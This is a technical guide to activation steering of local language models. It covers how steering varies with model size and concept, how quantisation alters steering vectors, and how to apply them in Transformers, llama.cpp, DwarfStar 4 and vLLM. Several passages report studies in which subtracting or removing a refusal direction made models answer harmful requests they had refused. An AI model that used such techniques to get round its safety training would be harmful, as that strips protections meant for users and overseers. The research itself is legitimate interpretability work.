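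#### Differences between families and concepts

Models of similar size differ more than the trend line would suggest. At about 4 billion parameters, the effect was 6.9 in Qwen3-4B and 29.4 in Phi-3.5-mini. Some of this difference may come from training, since the Qwen models were base models and the Phi-3.5 model was tuned to follow instructions. *How Far Can You Steer?* uses four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and still concludes that the usable range depends on the model.

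The effect of steering also depends on the concept. In Qwen3-8B, the average effect was 20.4 for objects and 7.5 for abstract concepts such as freedom. Billa found that steering between Europe and Asia raised the target's probability by 0.20 in Gemma-2-2B and about 0.77 in Llama-3.1-8B. A user who compared only this concept family would conclude that the larger model is much easier to steer, but could conclude the reverse from a different family or pair of models.

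How a steering vector is made can also change how small and large models compare, so any ranking of model sizes applies to a particular method. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) tests Gemma models from 2 to 27 billion parameters with vectors trained by gradient descent. A new training objective worked better than ordinary next-token training at every size, but the advantage was smaller in the larger models.

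Comparing raw steering strengths can mislead even among small models. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026), vectors taken from a trained classifier needed more than 20 times as much strength in Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-2-2B as in Llama-3.2-3B. In those first two models, the classifier vectors also needed about 20 times as much strength as difference-of-means vectors. If all three models had been tested at a single strength, at least one would probably have seemed impossible to steer or broken.

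### How much damage the model tolerates

A model that responds strongly to a push isn't necessarily easy to steer, because the same push might make its text incoherent. Hao and colleagues conclude that larger models are more resistant to this loss of coherence. In their multiple-choice tests, steering produced more of the intended answers up to a strength of 2 in Llama 3 8B and 6 in Llama 3 70B, and both models reached about the same peak. On the 540 questions that resembled real requests, the 8B model's coherence score also fell much faster than the 70B model's as the strength increased.

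Hao and colleagues describe the 70-billion-parameter model's curve as a horizontally stretched copy of the smaller model's. A difference in scale between the two models' residual streams would produce the same stretch. If a given α were a third as large relative to the residual stream in the larger model, that model would need three times the α for the same effect and would also start to break at three times the α. Its longer range would then be no advantage. The experiment used raw strengths, so it can't rule this out.

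There are two more reasons for doubt. Llama 3 70B itself graded coherence, and it may have favoured text from the same model. And in the MMLU tests at strength 2, the larger model did worse than the smaller one at every number of pairs from 1 to 89. Those figures are rough, because Hao and colleagues used only the 285 development questions of MMLU. Still, their evidence for greater resistance is limited to coherence and doesn't cover knowledge.

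Deshpande and colleagues compared OLMo-2 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters and found the smaller one better overall. They steered towards four behaviours (unfaithfulness to a source text, toxicity, hallucination and sycophancy) and computed the vector in four ways, for 16 comparisons. In each, they tried ten strengths on 100 prompts and let the models write up to 256 tokens. One language model graded the behaviour and another graded coherence, and they used a formula to measure the variety of words in each answer.

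The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three scores, which is low whenever any one of them is low. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a harmonic mean of 0.25, so a strongly steered but incoherent answer gets a low overall score. The 7-billion-parameter model scored significantly higher in eight comparisons and the 32-billion-parameter model in two, with no clear difference in the other six. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 16 such tests. The smaller model also had the higher average for behaviour alone.

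As the steering strength increased, the larger model's answers became longer, while the smaller model's mostly became shorter. The larger model's answers to different prompts also became similar to each other more quickly. Including this similarity in the combined score would have increased the smaller model's lead.

Here, too, both models were tested at the same raw strength values. Deshpande and colleagues steered every layer, so the 32-billion model, which has more layers, was steered more times per token. Its best settings could lie at strengths the experiment covered poorly or missed. Deshpande and colleagues limit their conclusion to this pair of models and note that earlier findings on model size were contradictory.

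Neither comparison includes a model below 7 billion parameters. Billa provides a little evidence from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Subtracting half the refusal vector at layer 13 made the model comply, in readable text, with requests it had refused. At strengths of 2 and above, the text degenerated into repetition. So a 1-billion-parameter model can have a usable range of steering strengths for a disposition such as refusal, but Billa didn't run the same test on a larger Llama model.

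Small models may tolerate less steering because their features interfere with each other more. A model represents more features than its residual stream has dimensions, so the features' directions overlap, and pushing along one also moves the others a little. *Angular Steering* (2025), which rotates activations in a plane instead of adding a vector, attributes some of its accuracy losses to this interference and states that smaller models are more susceptible.

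A smaller model's narrower residual stream could by itself make directions overlap more. Two random directions in a stream with d entries have a typical cosine similarity of 1/√d. That is 0.022 for Llama-3.2-1B (2,048 entries) and 0.016 for Llama-3.1-8B (4,096 entries), so the overlap is about 1.4 times larger in the smaller model. This rough calculation doesn't predict how much sooner a small model will break, because trained features aren't random directions and a smaller model may also represent fewer of them.

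### Comparing two sizes fairly

Finding out which of two models tolerates steering better requires steering each one until its behaviour changes by the same amount, then comparing how much their output deteriorates. None of the five studies does this across model sizes, but a home user can partly fill the gap by running the comparison on their own models.

Suppose a 3-billion model reaches the desired change with a push of 10% of its residual norm and loses 6 points of accuracy on maths problems. An 8-billion model needs 30% but loses only 2 points. The smaller model responds more to a given push, yet the larger one is the better choice if the maths matters. (These numbers are invented.)

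The following procedure keeps the comparison fair:

1. Use the same contrast pairs and test prompts for both models, but compute the vector and measure the residual norm separately for each.
2. Choose the layer and a range of strengths for each model on half of the prompts, searching equally thoroughly in both.
3. On the other half, score the behaviour at each strength. If the score is a probability p, compare changes in log(p/(1 − p)), so that a model near 0% or 100% isn't at a disadvantage.
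4. Pick a change that both models can reach, find the strength that produces it in each, and compare the failure rates and written problem-solving at those strengths.

If one model can't reach the intended change at any usable strength, the models can't be compared at an equal effect. Peak A_lin can help explain the failure when the concept is a single word, but agreement between contrast pairs is more useful for a manner or disposition.

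## What quantisation does to steering

The procedure for comparing two model sizes can also compare two copies of one model, such as the 16-bit original and the 4-bit file that fits on a home graphics card. Steering vectors computed on an INT8 or NF4 copy point in nearly the same direction as those computed on the original, and they steer about as well. But in one popular model, quantisation alone reduced accuracy several times as much as moderate steering did.

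### From rounded weights to a different vector

Rounding leaves most of a quantised model's weights slightly wrong. A layer multiplies its input by these weights and adds up the products, which makes its output slightly wrong too, and the next layer starts from that output. By the middle of the model, the residual stream for a text x is

$$h_q(x) = h(x) + D(x)$$

where h(x) is the full-precision stream and D(x) is the accumulated error. The vector computed on the quantised model is then

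$$v_q = v + \bar D_{\text{with}} - \bar D_{\text{without}}$$

Any error that is the same for every text cancels in this subtraction, but error that varies from text to text does not (Varshney, 2026, *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*). Averaging over more pairs shrinks the random part of this variation, but not any systematic difference between the errors on texts with the behaviour and those without it.

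Steering a quantised model therefore adds a slightly different vector to a slightly different residual stream. The layers after the steered one also have rounded weights, so they may respond differently to the sum.

A user can steer a quantised model with a transferred vector, which comes from the full-precision model, or a refitted one, which comes from the quantised model itself. In the toy hotel model, suppose that rounding raises the second entry of the stream by 0.3 on every text. On kind reviews only, it also lowers the first entry by 0.2 on average and raises the third by 0.3. The change to the second entry cancels in the refitted vector, which is (1.8, −1, 0.3). The transferred vector is still (2, −1, 0). Rounding changes the half-written review from (1, 2, 5) to (1, 2.3, 5).

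| | Probability of "lovely" at α = 0 | At α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 0.27 | 0.88 |
| Quantised, transferred vector | 0.21 | 0.85 |
| Quantised, refitted vector | 0.21 | 0.82 |

More than half of the total loss comes from the model's different starting point, which no vector at α = 1 would fix. The transferred vector does better here only because the toy model has no rounded layers above the steered one. In a real model, either vector could do better.

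Makarov found that NF4 moved the average activations of Gemma-2-2B and Granite-3.1-2B by 7 to 11% of their length, while INT8 moved them by 2 to 3%.

### A few very large entries

The rounding error in one entry of a layer's output is

$$\text{error}_i = \sum_j E_{ij}\,x_j$$

where x is the layer's input and E_ij is the error in the weight that connects input entry j to output entry i. A very large input entry multiplies the errors in all its weights. Suppose a layer has 3,584 inputs, as in Qwen2.5-7B, and each weight is off by about 0.001 in a random direction. If 3,583 of the inputs are about 1 in size, their errors mostly cancel and leave a total of about 0.06. A single input of 260 adds 0.26.

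If the large entry has the same value on every text, its error cancels when you compute the vector, though it still shifts the stream. Large values at particular tokens are a bigger problem. At layer 20 of Granite, the first token of a text had a median norm of 4,146, compared with 14.4 for the other tokens. Makarov left the first token out of the averages because it would have dominated the difference of means. Computing vectors from the last token of each text avoids this problem.

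The usual INT8 implementation, LLM.int8() from the bitsandbytes library, handles the largest activations separately for this reason. Makarov notes that it also rounds most of the other activation columns to 8 bits for the multiplication. Unlike NF4, it therefore quantises activations as well as weights, although the stream between layers stays at 16 bits.

This treatment is meant to preserve a model's accuracy and might not protect the directions needed for steering. But Bhandari and Wade's measurements don't suggest that a large residual norm makes a vector fragile. Of their four models, Gemma-2-9B had the largest norm and its vectors changed least under NF4, while Llama-3.1-8B had the smallest norm and its vectors changed most. Four models are too few to establish a pattern, and a large norm doesn't always come from a few large entries.

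### How far the vector turns

Bhandari and Wade computed a separate vector at each precision from the same contrast pairs, for sentiment in three models and for answer length in four. They repeated this five times with fresh pairs. The cosine similarity with the full-precision vector was 0.989 to 0.998 for INT8 and 0.945 to 0.990 for NF4.

The cosine is also the share of a push that still points along the original direction. The rest of the push points sideways, at a right angle to it:

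| | Cosine | Angle | Along the original direction | Sideways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INT8, closest | 0.998 | 4° | 99.8% | 6% |
| INT8, furthest | 0.989 | 9° | 98.9% | 15% |
| NF4, closest | 0.990 | 8° | 99.0% | 14% |
| NF4, furthest | 0.945 | 19° | 94.5% | 33% |

In the worst case, Llama, the push along the original direction is only 5.5% weaker, and raising α by 6% would make up for that. The sideways part is much larger but not necessarily harmful. It could be random error, which has little effect on behaviour at this size, or reflect a real change in how the quantised model represents the behaviour.

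#### How much change is just noise

Two vectors for the same behaviour in the same model also differ if they come from different examples. Varshney therefore argues that a cosine is hard to interpret without a noise floor, the similarity to expect from sampling alone. To estimate it, you split the examples into random halves, compute a vector from each half, and compare the two. The expected cosine is about

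$$\frac{1}{1+4/\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{n\rho^2}{d}$$

where n is the number of texts of each kind before splitting and d is the number of entries in the stream. The separation ρ is the distance between the two averages divided by the typical standard deviation of one entry. More texts or a clearer separation bring the floor closer to 1.

Varshney tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model with fewer than 2 billion parameters, using a refusal vector built from 89 harmful and 89 harmless prompts. With ρ at 61 and d at 1,536, the formula gives a floor of 0.982. Varshney simulated the quantisation with a program that rounded the weights in small groups, each with its own scale and offset.

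| | Average weight error | Cosine with full precision | Split-half cosine in the quantised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 0.6% | 0.9999 | 0.9827 |
| 4 bits | 10.7% | 0.9647 | 0.9803 |

At 4 bits, the steering vector pointed about 15 degrees away from the full-precision vector, more than sampling noise can explain. The cosine between the two vectors was 0.016 lower than the split-half cosine, a gap three times the standard deviation between random splits. Noisier estimates at 4 bits don't explain the gap either, because they would also have lowered the split-half cosine, which was almost the same as at full precision (0.9825).

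Varshney detected no change in the vector's direction at 8 bits, but the test could have missed a small rotation. Both precisions used the same prompts, so the two vectors shared much of their sampling noise, which cancelled when they were compared. This can keep the cosine above the noise floor even when the vector has turned slightly.

The same reasoning applies to *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chhabra and Khalili, 2025). They quantised Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B to 8 bits with LLM.int8() and with AWQ, which uses recorded activations to identify the weights that matter most. The refitted refusal vectors had cosines of 0.990 to 0.996 with the originals. Chhabra and Khalili report using 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts to compute the vector, so Varshney is mistaken in objecting that the 0.996 can't be interpreted because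 the number of prompts is missing. With that number, Varshney's formula puts the floor at 0.967 or 0.987, depending on how the separation measured in the 1.5-billion-parameter model carries over to a wider one. The 0.996 is above both, so it isn't evidence that the vector turned.

Chhabra and Khalili also repeated the search for the best layer and token position in each quantised model and found the same ones as before. In models compressed by deleting half the weights, the cosines were only 0.34 to 0.90. Rounding weights to 8 bits therefore disturbed the refusal direction far less than removing weights did.

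### Comparison at matched effect

A vector can keep its direction and still become more expensive to use, if the quantised model loses more of its ability when steered.

To find out, Bhandari and Wade compare the two copies at matched effect, which means steering both to the same change in behaviour, as in the comparison of two model sizes above:

1. Steer the full-precision model at a range of strengths and note the largest change in behaviour. The target is half of that change, or a smaller share if reaching half costs 10 points of accuracy or more.
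2. For each copy, find the strength α* that reaches the target. The two strengths can differ.
3. Measure each copy's accuracy unsteered and at its own α*. The drop between them is the cost of steering.
4. Subtract the full-precision cost from the quantised cost.

If a(α) is the accuracy at strength α and q marks the quantised copy, the result is

$$\Delta = \left[a_q(0) - a_q(\alpha_q^*)\right] - \left[a(0) - a(\alpha^*)\right]$$

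For example, if steering lowers the original's accuracy from 0.86 to 0.82 and the quantised copy's from 0.84 to 0.79, the drops are 0.04 and 0.05, and Δ is +0.01. A positive Δ means that steering lowers the quantised copy's accuracy more than the original's.

Bhandari and Wade did this for sentiment in three models, with five runs for each model at each precision. They scored the sentiment of the output with a classifier and measured accuracy on GSM8K maths problems. Before collecting the data, they decided to treat the accuracy losses as equivalent if the whole 90% interval for Δ lay between −0.03 and +0.03.

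| | INT8 minus full precision | NF4 minus full precision |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.011 (−0.039 to +0.016) | +0.014 (−0.016 to +0.043) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.012 (−0.039 to +0.063) | +0.012 (−0.055 to +0.079) |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | −0.024 (−0.070 to +0.022) | −0.080 (−0.135 to −0.024) |
| All three | −0.010 (−0.026 to +0.007) | −0.017 (−0.067 to +0.033) |

The combined INT8 result meets the criterion for equivalence. The NF4 result is inconclusive because its interval extends past the margin on both sides. Steering could reduce an NF4 model's accuracy by 3.3 points more than it reduces the original model's, or by 6.7 points less. No single-model result is precise enough to show equivalence, even for INT8.

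Bhandari and Wade acknowledge that the equivalence result is preliminary. They had planned a formal test on twelve combinations of model and behaviour, but this one covers only three, and only moderate steering. They refitted all the vectors, so the comparison doesn't show how much worse a transferred vector would perform.

Reaching the target took between 0.74 and 1.12 times the full-precision strength, and the ratio was not consistently above or below 1. A strength tuned on the original model is therefore a reasonable starting point for the quantised copy, but it can be off by about a quarter.

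Quantisation preserved the shape of the answer-length curves. In Llama, steering to the target length lowered accuracy by an average of 23 points at INT8 and 2 points at 16 bits, but the INT8 drop had a standard deviation of 33 points between runs, so the difference could easily be chance.

### What quantisation costs before any steering

The matched-effect result subtracts each copy's own unsteered accuracy, so it excludes any accuracy lost to quantisation. Bhandari and Wade report the unsteered accuracy separately. The table shows GSM8K scores at α = 0 from the answer-length runs.

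| | 16 bits | INT8 | NF4 | Loss from 16 bits to NF4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.911 | 0.906 | 0.877 | 3 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.863 | 0.874 | 0.842 | 2 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.817 | 0.824 | 0.767 | 5 points |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.545 | 0.480 | 0.365 | 18 points |

Under NF4, Mistral solved a third fewer problems. Moderate sentiment steering at 16 bits lowered scores by only 2 to 5 points. Mistral's figures were nearly the same in the separate sentiment runs, where its score fell from 0.544 to 0.351. The fall remained after Bhandari and Wade corrected the program that read the models' answers, which had marked some correct answers as wrong. They describe the other three models as varying by less than four points, although Gemma's score fell by five.

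Mistral's low starting score may help explain why steering appeared to lower it less under NF4 than at 16 bits. As Bhandari and Wade point out, a model that solves fewer problems has fewer to lose. But this can only shrink the loss to zero, and the estimate implies a gain. Steering lowered each model's score by 2 to 5 points at 16 bits, so a difference of −8 points between the NF4 and 16-bit losses implies that the steered NF4 model scored 3 to 6 points higher than the unsteered one. The interval is wide enough for this gain to be chance, so it isn't evidence that steering repairs a damaged model.

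Quantisation can change a model's behaviour as well as its ability. In Makarov's experiments, NF4 raised the average toxicity of Granite's unsteered output by 12%. On Gemma-2-2B the increase was 8%, but it was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests. NF4 also made the models slightly more repetitive, which may account for part of the increase in toxicity. INT8 had no significant effect on toxicity or repetition.

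Refusals can change even more. Varshney cites a study by Kadadekar in which 4-bit quantisation reduced refusals by 12 to 68 percentage points while output quality held up. A quantised model that still writes well may therefore behave differently from the original before you add a steering vector.

### Using a full-precision vector on a quantised model

Of these researchers, only Makarov reports how well transferred and refitted vectors steer the same models. Makarov steered the base versions of Gemma-2-2B and Granite-3.1-2B away from toxic language, using vectors derived from 2,000 toxic and 2,000 harmless comments. Each model continued 3,000 prompts that already had a toxic tone, and a classifier scored each continuation for toxicity from 0 to 1.

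The main subject is a more elaborate form of steering that sorts the activations of the toxic comments into clusters and gives each cluster its own shift. Every token gets a mixture of these shifts, usually with more weight on the clusters closest to it. The average of the shifts, weighted by cluster size, equals the difference of means. Most of the clustered maps changed under quantisation about as much as the plain vector did.

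#### How much NF4 changed the vector

NF4 moved the difference-of-means vector by 11 to 13% of its length. When the vector was computed from the averages of whole comments, its cosine with the original was 0.993 to 0.996. The lowest cosine in Bhandari and Wade's Llama model was 0.945, which corresponds to a shift of about 33% between vectors of equal length. The behaviours, texts and methods of averaging also differed, so this comparison doesn't show that smaller models are less sensitive to rounding.

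Makarov compared the shift with the effect of changing the data. Recomputing the vectors at full precision on random samples of 80% of the comments moved them between a quarter and half as far as NF4 did. Those samples overlap heavily, though. If v is the variance of a single text's activations and N is the number of texts, the average of an 80% sample differs from the full average with variance

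$$\left(\tfrac{1}{0.8}-1\right)\frac{v}{N} = \frac{v}{4N}$$

The averages of two entirely separate sets of N texts differ with variance 2v/N, which is eight times as much, so the typical distance is √8 (about 2.8) times as large. By this estimate, the NF4 shift is 0.7 to 1.5 times as large as the shift from collecting new comments. Quantising the model may therefore change the vector about as much as writing new contrast pairs would.

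#### How well the vector still steered

Without steering, the average toxicity at full precision was 0.167 for Gemma and 0.213 for Granite. At a strength of 3, the plain vector lowered these scores to 0.025 and 0.050, reductions of 85% and 76%.

Steering still removed most of the toxicity under both INT8 and NF4 quantisation. The most effective clustered map removed 88 to 92% at the same strength. Makarov reports the plain vector's result on the quantised models only relative to that map, but the figures imply that it removed roughly 70 to 90%.

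The comparison of transferred and refitted versions covers only NF4, with the plain vector and three clustered maps each tested at three strengths on both models. For the plain vector and two of the maps, toxicity did not differ significantly between the transferred and refitted versions in any comparison. The third map left more toxicity when refitted than when transferred in four of its six comparisons. Its average push changes a lot with any refit, even at full precision, so the difference probably has little to do with quantisation.

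The difference isn't significant but could still be real, since Makarov did not test for equivalence. Based on the 95% intervals, though, transferring adds at most 14% to the toxicity that remains after plain steering. For Granite at strength 3, that is at most 0.007. NF4 alone raised the unsteered model's toxicity by about 0.026, nearly four times as much.

These results cover one behaviour in continuations of up to 50 tokens. A transferred vector could still be worse at maintaining a manner over a long conversation, where small errors have more time to build up.

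### Evidence from larger and smaller models

Wu and colleagues steered Qwen3-32B towards single concepts at 16 bits and at 8 bits. Steering raised the log-probability of the concept's words, relative to the paired concept's words, by 4.3 at one precision and 4.9 at the other, and the intervals overlapped. The paper's main text and appendix differ on which figure belongs to which precision. The 8-bit run probably gave the 4.9 figure, because the results table lists 4.9 for this model and the models above 14 billion parameters in that table ran quantised.

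This supports the idea that 8-bit quantisation has little effect on steering, but the evidence comes from a single model about four times the size of an 8-billion-parameter one. The experiment wasn't designed to test equivalence and didn't include a 4-bit run of the same model.

There is less evidence on whether steering still works in models below 2 billion parameters. Varshney applied full-precision refusal vectors to Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct at three precisions and collected 45,000 answers. The refusal rates remain unpublished because the program that detected refusals only searched for typical phrases, and nobody had checked it against human judgement. An error of a few percentage points could have looked like an effect of quantisation.

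Two of Varshney's results, however, are too large for such errors to explain. Removing the refusal direction from the activations strongly reduced refusals of harmful prompts at every precision. Adding the vector at the length of the stream (c = 1) made the model refuse almost all harmless prompts, but at c = 4 it refused none, at any precision. The output may have become incoherent at that strength, though Varshney did not measure its quality. So a transferred vector can have a strong effect in a quantised model of this size, but it is unclear how much of the effect quantisation removes.

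### Formats and precisions with little or no evidence

Most of this evidence comes from the bitsandbytes versions of INT8 and NF4. Many people run other formats at home, and the gaps matter for them:

| Format or precision | What these studies cover |
|---|---|
| GGUF, the file format of llama.cpp and related programs | Nothing |
| GPTQ, which estimates how rounding each weight affects the output | Nothing |
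| AWQ | Refusal vectors in two models at 8 bits |
| 2 to 3 bits | Nothing |
| Activations rounded along with the weights | Only the partial rounding in LLM.int8() |
| Models below 2 billion parameters | One model, with simulated quantisation for the vector comparison |

A GGUF file can hold weights at many precisions, so a result for one file may not apply to another. Varshney's simulated 4-bit format, which has a scale and an offset for each small group of weights, resembles some GGUF formats more closely than NF4 does. In that format, the steering vector turned by 15 degrees, within the range Bhandari and Wade found for NF4. A good 4-bit GGUF file could plausibly behave similarly, but these results don't test that directly.

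A rough calculation suggests more caution at 2 to 3 bits. With evenly spaced levels, the gap between neighbouring levels is proportional to 1/(2ᵇ − 1) for b bits. Going from 8 to 4 bits widens the gap by a factor of 17, which matches the increase in weight error in Varshney's simulation. The vector's sideways shift grew by a similar factor, from about 1.4% to 27% of the part along the original direction. Going from 4 to 3 bits widens the gap by a factor of 2.1, and going from 4 to 2 bits widens it by a factor of 5.

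If the sideways shift kept growing in proportion, the vector in that experiment would turn by about 30 degrees at 3 bits and 54 degrees at 2 bits. At 2 bits, a refitted vector would keep only about 60% of its push along the original direction. The true figures could be better or worse, because good low-bit methods round more accurately than this estimate assumes, but errors may grow faster than in proportion once the model starts to fail. Still, the estimate suggests that results from 4-bit models may not hold at 2 bits.

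Rounding the activations as well could affect steering more directly. Steering adds a vector that was absent when the quantisation scales were set, and a large one could push the activations outside the range those scales cover. Bhandari and Wade excluded methods that round activations from their experiments so they could attribute any effect to the rounded weights.

### Transferring or refitting

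Refitting the vector on the quantised model is the better default for most home users. It needs only a few hundred forward passes and uses the same file the user will steer. It may also be the only option, because computing a vector at full precision requires a machine that can run the uncompressed model.

Transferring a published vector makes sense when the vector is good and the contrast pairs aren't available. Makarov's results suggest that little is lost at NF4, but the vector must still come from the same version of the model (base or chat), and its layer numbering and scale must match.

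Before computing or downloading any vector, it is worth measuring the quantised model unsteered:

1. Run it on about 200 problems that it has to solve in writing, and compare the score with that of the 16-bit model or, if that doesn't fit in memory, an 8-bit copy. Use the same problems and prompts for both.
2. If the score is much lower, as it was for Mistral, try a different format or another model of similar size. Steering is unlikely to restore the lost ability.
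3. Score the behaviour itself at α = 0. If quantisation has already changed it, a strength tuned on the original may lead to a different result.
4. Measure the residual norm again, then repeat the strength search around the original setting, including strengths about a quarter lower and higher.

The following code compares a transferred vector with one refitted from contrast pairs. `old` is the transferred vector, and `pos` and `neg` are 32-bit arrays recorded on the quantised model, with one row per text and the pairs in the same order.

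```python
import numpy as np

def direction(rows):
    v = pos[rows].mean(axis=0) - neg[rows].mean(axis=0)
    return v / np.linalg.norm(v)

rng = np.random.default_rng(0)
half = len(pos) // 2
splits = []
for _ in range(200):
    order = rng.permutation(len(pos))
    splits.append(direction(order[:half]) @ direction(order[half:]))

new = direction(np.arange(len(pos)))
print("transferred vs refitted:", new @ old / np.linalg.norm(old))
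print("noise floor:", np.mean(splits), "+/-", np.std(splits))
```

If the first cosine is more than two standard deviations below the noise floor, the vectors differ by more than sampling noise. Quantisation may be the cause, but so may different contrast pairs, a different prompt format or the wrong layer. A low cosine doesn't show which vector steers better, which requires comparing the two at matched effect.

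## Running steering in local software

Once you have a steering vector, a program has to add it to the model's residual stream while the model runs. You can do this with a command-line option in llama.cpp, a few lines of Python in the Transformers library, or a plug-in in vLLM. These programs don't all apply the vector in the same way, so the same vector at the same strength can have different effects.

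### Storage and computing costs

A set of steering vectors for Gemma-2-2B, one for each of its 26 layers, contains 59,904 numbers (2,304 per layer) and takes up about 240 KB at 4 bytes per number. The model's weights take up about 1.3 GB even at 4 bits each, more than 5,000 times as much.

Adding all 26 vectors takes 59,904 additions per token, while the model does about 2.6 billion multiplications. Any noticeable slowdown comes from the software. A hook written in Python makes the graphics card start a few extra operations at every steered layer. This adds a fixed amount of time, which is a larger share of the total in a small, fast model.

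The hardware therefore only has to run the model. At 16 bits, Gemma-2-2B takes about 5.2 GB and fits on an 8 GB graphics card, while Gemma-2-9B takes 18.4 GB and fits on a 24 GB RTX 4090. In *Large Language Model Deployment on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices*, Maliakkal, Makin and colleagues (2026) consider a 7-billion-parameter model at 4 bits feasible on a phone with 4 GB of memory, but they estimate that the model needs around 4 GB, which leaves no memory for the phone's other software.

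### Hooks in Transformers

Transformers runs models in PyTorch, which can call a user's function whenever a layer finishes. This function, a forward hook, receives the layer's output and can return a changed version for the next layer. *Implementing activation steering*, a blog post for beginners, compares several ways of writing the code. This version works for most Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models:

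```python
def steer(layer, v, alpha, last_only=True):
    def hook(module, args, output):
        h = (output[0] if isinstance(output, tuple) else output).clone()
        part = h[:, -1:] if last_only else h
        part += (alpha * v).to(h)
        return (h, *output[1:]) if isinstance(output, tuple) else h
    return layer.register_forward_hook(hook)

handle = steer(model.model.layers[12], v, alpha=1.0)
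# generate text here
handle.remove()
```

With `last_only=True`, the hook steers the final prompt token and then each new token. With `last_only=False`, it steers every prompt token and each new token. The strength can change with every request, and a similar hook can record the activations needed to compute the vector. The code also works on INT8 and NF4 models.

*saklas* (a9lim, 2026) provides a terminal program and a server that run on Transformers, for people who would rather not write code. The server accepts requests in the OpenAI and Ollama formats, so an existing chat program can use a steered model, and users can set the steering strength for each request. The terminal program runs comfortably on a MacBook, but 4-bit and 8-bit models need an Nvidia card.

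Saklas can also have the model write its own contrast pairs, five for each of nine situations. The model sometimes swaps the two sides of a pair, which reverses the vector, so the pairs are worth reading before use.

By default, saklas steers every layer, using PCA directions instead of differences of means. After each addition it restores the stream's original length:

$$h' = \lVert h\rVert\,\frac{h+\alpha v}{\lVert h+\alpha v\rVert}$$

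The next layer rescales its input, so it computes the same update whether or not Saklas rescales the stream first. But Saklas's rescaling affects how large that update is relative to the stream it is added to. If a push is as long as the stream and at a right angle to it, adding it without rescaling makes the stream 1.41 times as long, so later updates are only 71% as large relative to the stream. Saklas's rescaling prevents this reduction.

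a9lim reports that text stays coherent at α between 0.3 and 0.6 and turns to gibberish between 0.8 and 1, and that this scale is roughly the same across model families. These ranges are only a starting point, because Bhandari and Wade's operating windows still differed almost sixfold after normalising.

### Control vectors in llama.cpp

Steering vectors are called control vectors in llama.cpp, which runs models from GGUF files. Willison's *Representation Engineering* describes an early method by Theia Vogel for Mistral-7B. Vogel records the model's activations on prompts such as "Act extremely happy" and "Act extremely sad", then uses PCA to find a direction that represents the difference.

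A similar tool comes with the program. The documentation for llama.cpp's *cvector-generator* shows it computing vectors directly from a 4-bit GGUF file, which makes them refitted vectors. It uses PCA unless the user adds `--method mean`. The source code, llama.cpp's *cvector-generator.cpp*, shows what happens to each pair:

1. The tool takes one line from a file of positive prompts and the matching line from a file of negative ones. It pads the shorter text with spaces until both have the same number of tokens.
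2. It runs both texts and saves the output of every layer except the last, at every token, as 32-bit numbers.
3. It subtracts the two sets of activations token by token and drops the positions where they are the same.
4. After the last pair, it combines the remaining differences into one vector per layer, by PCA or averaging, and writes them to a GGUF file.

The tool subtracts the activations of two paired texts position by position. If the texts differ only in a final answer letter, everything before the letter cancels, and averaging the differences at the last position gives the same direction as the ordinary difference of means. If the texts begin with opposite instructions, the differences at every later token count as well. Instructions of different lengths also misalign the texts, so the tool subtracts the activations of unrelated words. Pairs with equal numbers of tokens avoid this.

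To apply the vector, the documentation uses options like these:

```sh
llama-cli -m model.gguf \
  --control-vector-scaled control_vector.gguf 0.8 \
  --control-vector-layer-range 10 31
```

The exact form of the options can change between versions, and `--help` shows the current one. The options take effect when the program starts, so changing the strength requires restarting it. The example steers 22 layers at once, so a strength tuned for a single layer will usually be far too high. Setting both ends of the layer range to the same number steers only that layer.

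The documentation also recommends layers above 10. Layer 10 is about a third of the way up the 32-layer Llama 3 8B, but nearly two thirds of the way up Llama-3.2-1B.

Before reusing a strength from elsewhere, check how long the stored vectors are:

```python
import numpy as np
from gguf import GGUFReader

for t in GGUFReader("control_vector.gguf").tensors:
    print(t.name, np.linalg.norm(t.data))
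```

### The different operation in DwarfStar 4

DwarfStar 4 has built-in steering, but it runs only DeepSeek V4 Flash, a 284-billion-parameter model, on machines with at least 128 GB of memory (antirez, 2026). It is a separate program that adapts some of llama.cpp's code, though Goedecke calls it a stripped-down llama.cpp. Its vector file also differs from llama.cpp's and contains 43 directions of 4,096 numbers each.

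The formula in DS4's *Directional Steering* is not the usual h + αv:

$$y' = y - s\,d\,(d\cdot y)$$

Here y is the output of a layer's feed-forward block, which follows attention. The user can steer the attention output instead, or both. The direction d has length 1, and s is the scale. The edit multiplies the component of y along d by 1 − s, so s = 1 removes that component, s = −1 doubles it and s = 2 reverses it.

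Adding a vector shifts every token's activations by the same amount, but the size of the DwarfStar formula's edit depends on how far the activations already point along the steering vector. In the toy hotel model, the unfinished review (1, 2, 5) is at a right angle to the steering vector (2, −1, 0), so the formula would change nothing at any scale, although adding the vector made "lovely" much more likely. Where the activations already point away from the behaviour, a negative scale pushes them further away.

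The documentation's example builds a direction from 100 pairs of terse and detailed prompts. Asked why databases use indexes, the model wrote 67 words at s = −1, 136 unsteered and 140 at s = 1. Its answer to a question about DNS grew from 44 words to 171 at s = 2. These are single answers, so they are weak evidence of the average effect. Scales of −2 or −3 made the model repeat itself on some prompts.

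The program computes directions from the same running model it steers, which rules out many of the mismatches below. Users set the scale on the command line. None of the server request fields that antirez lists is for steering.

### Plug-ins for vLLM and options on a Mac

vLLM is a server program built to handle many requests at once. Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *vLLM Hook v1*, write that it doesn't let users read or change a model's internal states. The documentation for vLLM does list a feature for extracting hidden states, so some reading is now possible, but steering still calls for a plug-in.

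The vLLM Hook plug-in reads the steering method, strength, layers and vector from a configuration file, and each request can override them. To save time, vLLM records the graphics card's operations once and replays them for later tokens. An ordinary Python hook wouldn't run during the replay, so the plug-in builds steering into the recording. Ko and colleagues report that this slows generation only slightly. The user has to compute the vector, though the plug-in can save the activations needed to do so.

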